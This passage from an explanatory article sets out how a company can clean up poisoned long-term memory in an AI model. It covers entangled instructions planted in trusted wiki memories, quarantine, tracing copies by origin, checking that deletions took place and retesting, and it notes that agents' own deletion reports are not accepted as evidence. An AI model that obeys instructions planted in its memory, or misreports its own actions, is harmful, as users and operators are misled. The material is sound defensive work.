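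Munirathinam designed the format, the recovery tool and the benchmark, and acknowledges that this is a self-evaluation. The winning procedure also relies on a field that the format provides, and thirty entries are too few for precise comparisons. Still, the weak result for content detectors is consistent with the tests by Nasr and colleagues, in which detectors missed texts that looked like ordinary company policy.

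No automatic procedure removed the fifth kind of poison without also destroying the useful memory. Munirathinam calls this kind entangled, meaning that an instruction sits inside an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source. One example is the memory that contains both the inspection interval and the attacker's instruction. It came from the company's own wiki, so a rule that removes memories from untrusted sources misses it. The procedures also delete whole entries, so removing the instruction means losing the interval. Memorywire's tool therefore sets aside suspicious entries of this kind for a person to review. Munirathinam suggests that future tools might remove only the harmful words.

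Because the company still has version 41, it can discard the mixed memory and write a new one from the approved page. This is easier than deciding which of the old words are safe.

The example also shows why a source field has to include the page and version: the company can then delete only the memories that came from versions 42 and 43. If the field contains only "wiki", the company must either trust all memories from the wiki or delete them all.

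### Cleaning up in order

Before deleting anything, the company should stop the assistant from writing to memory and pause any program that reorganises it. Memorywire's reference software, for example, runs a background job (every 60 seconds by default) that copies selected recent entries into long-term memory. Such a job could copy a planted entry just before someone deletes the original.

The company should next trace the copies by origin, using the same graph that identified the affected sessions. *Selective Revocation and Replay* proposes a similar approach, in which an operator names the suspicious starting points and the software revokes their influence without erasing all of the agent's useful knowledge. The company should also search memories and the extracted text of documents for similar wording, to find copies that nobody logged.

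The company then quarantines everything it has found. Moving the entries to a store that the assistant cannot search is safer than marking them as invalid, given what Shen and colleagues found. If the memory system offers only a mark, somebody should check that an ordinary search no longer returns a marked entry. Quarantine stops the harm immediately, and it leaves time to decide about each copy. Suppose the session that saved the mixed memory also saved the new phone number from version 43:

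| Copy | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Summary on the second wiki page | Writes a new summary from version 44 and sends it for approval |
| Memory that contains only the attacker's instruction | Deletes it |
| Memory with the inspection interval and the instruction | Deletes it and writes a new one from version 44 |
| Memory that contains only the new phone number | Releases it once a reviewer has confirmed the number, and records version 45 as its source |

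The last row matters because tracing by origin also catches honest information. Deleting all four copies would repeat the most common failure in MemSecBench.

Deleting an entry has to include deleting whatever the software made from it. *Deployment Time Memorization*, which concerns private information in agents' memories, notes that the same content may survive in summaries, embeddings and caches after the original record is gone, so it measures what remains in each layer separately.

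Somebody also has to check the store to confirm that the deletion took place. In memorywire's tests, Cognee, one of the five supported memory systems, did not expose the identifiers of its records, so requests to delete a particular entry did nothing. The agent's own report of a deletion is not enough, and Chen and colleagues did not accept such reports as evidence in their benchmark.

Finally, the company tests the assistant in new sessions, because an old conversation may still contain the planted text. The tester should ask about the machine, as after restoring the page, and check both the search results and the answer. A correct answer doesn't show that the planted memory is gone, since agents in MemSecBench ignored about 29% of the malicious memories they retrieved. The tester should also ask questions that depend on legitimate memories, such as what the inspection interval is, to check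 whether the cleanup has damaged them.

A search that returns nothing suspicious doesn't prove that every copy is gone, because an entry may still be stored but rank below better matches. It could return when somebody deletes those matches or asks a different question. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, MemCut, that tests ordinary retrieval separately from direct access to whatever is still stored. The company should also inspect the store directly, then switch memory writing back on and repeat the tests after the background jobs have run.

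These steps don't reach documents that have left the company. If an employee has sent an affected file to a supplier, the supplier's assistant may read the hidden instructions and copy them into its own documents. The company can only warn the supplier, and the warning should include the file's hash and the date the bad text first appeared so the supplier can search for copies.
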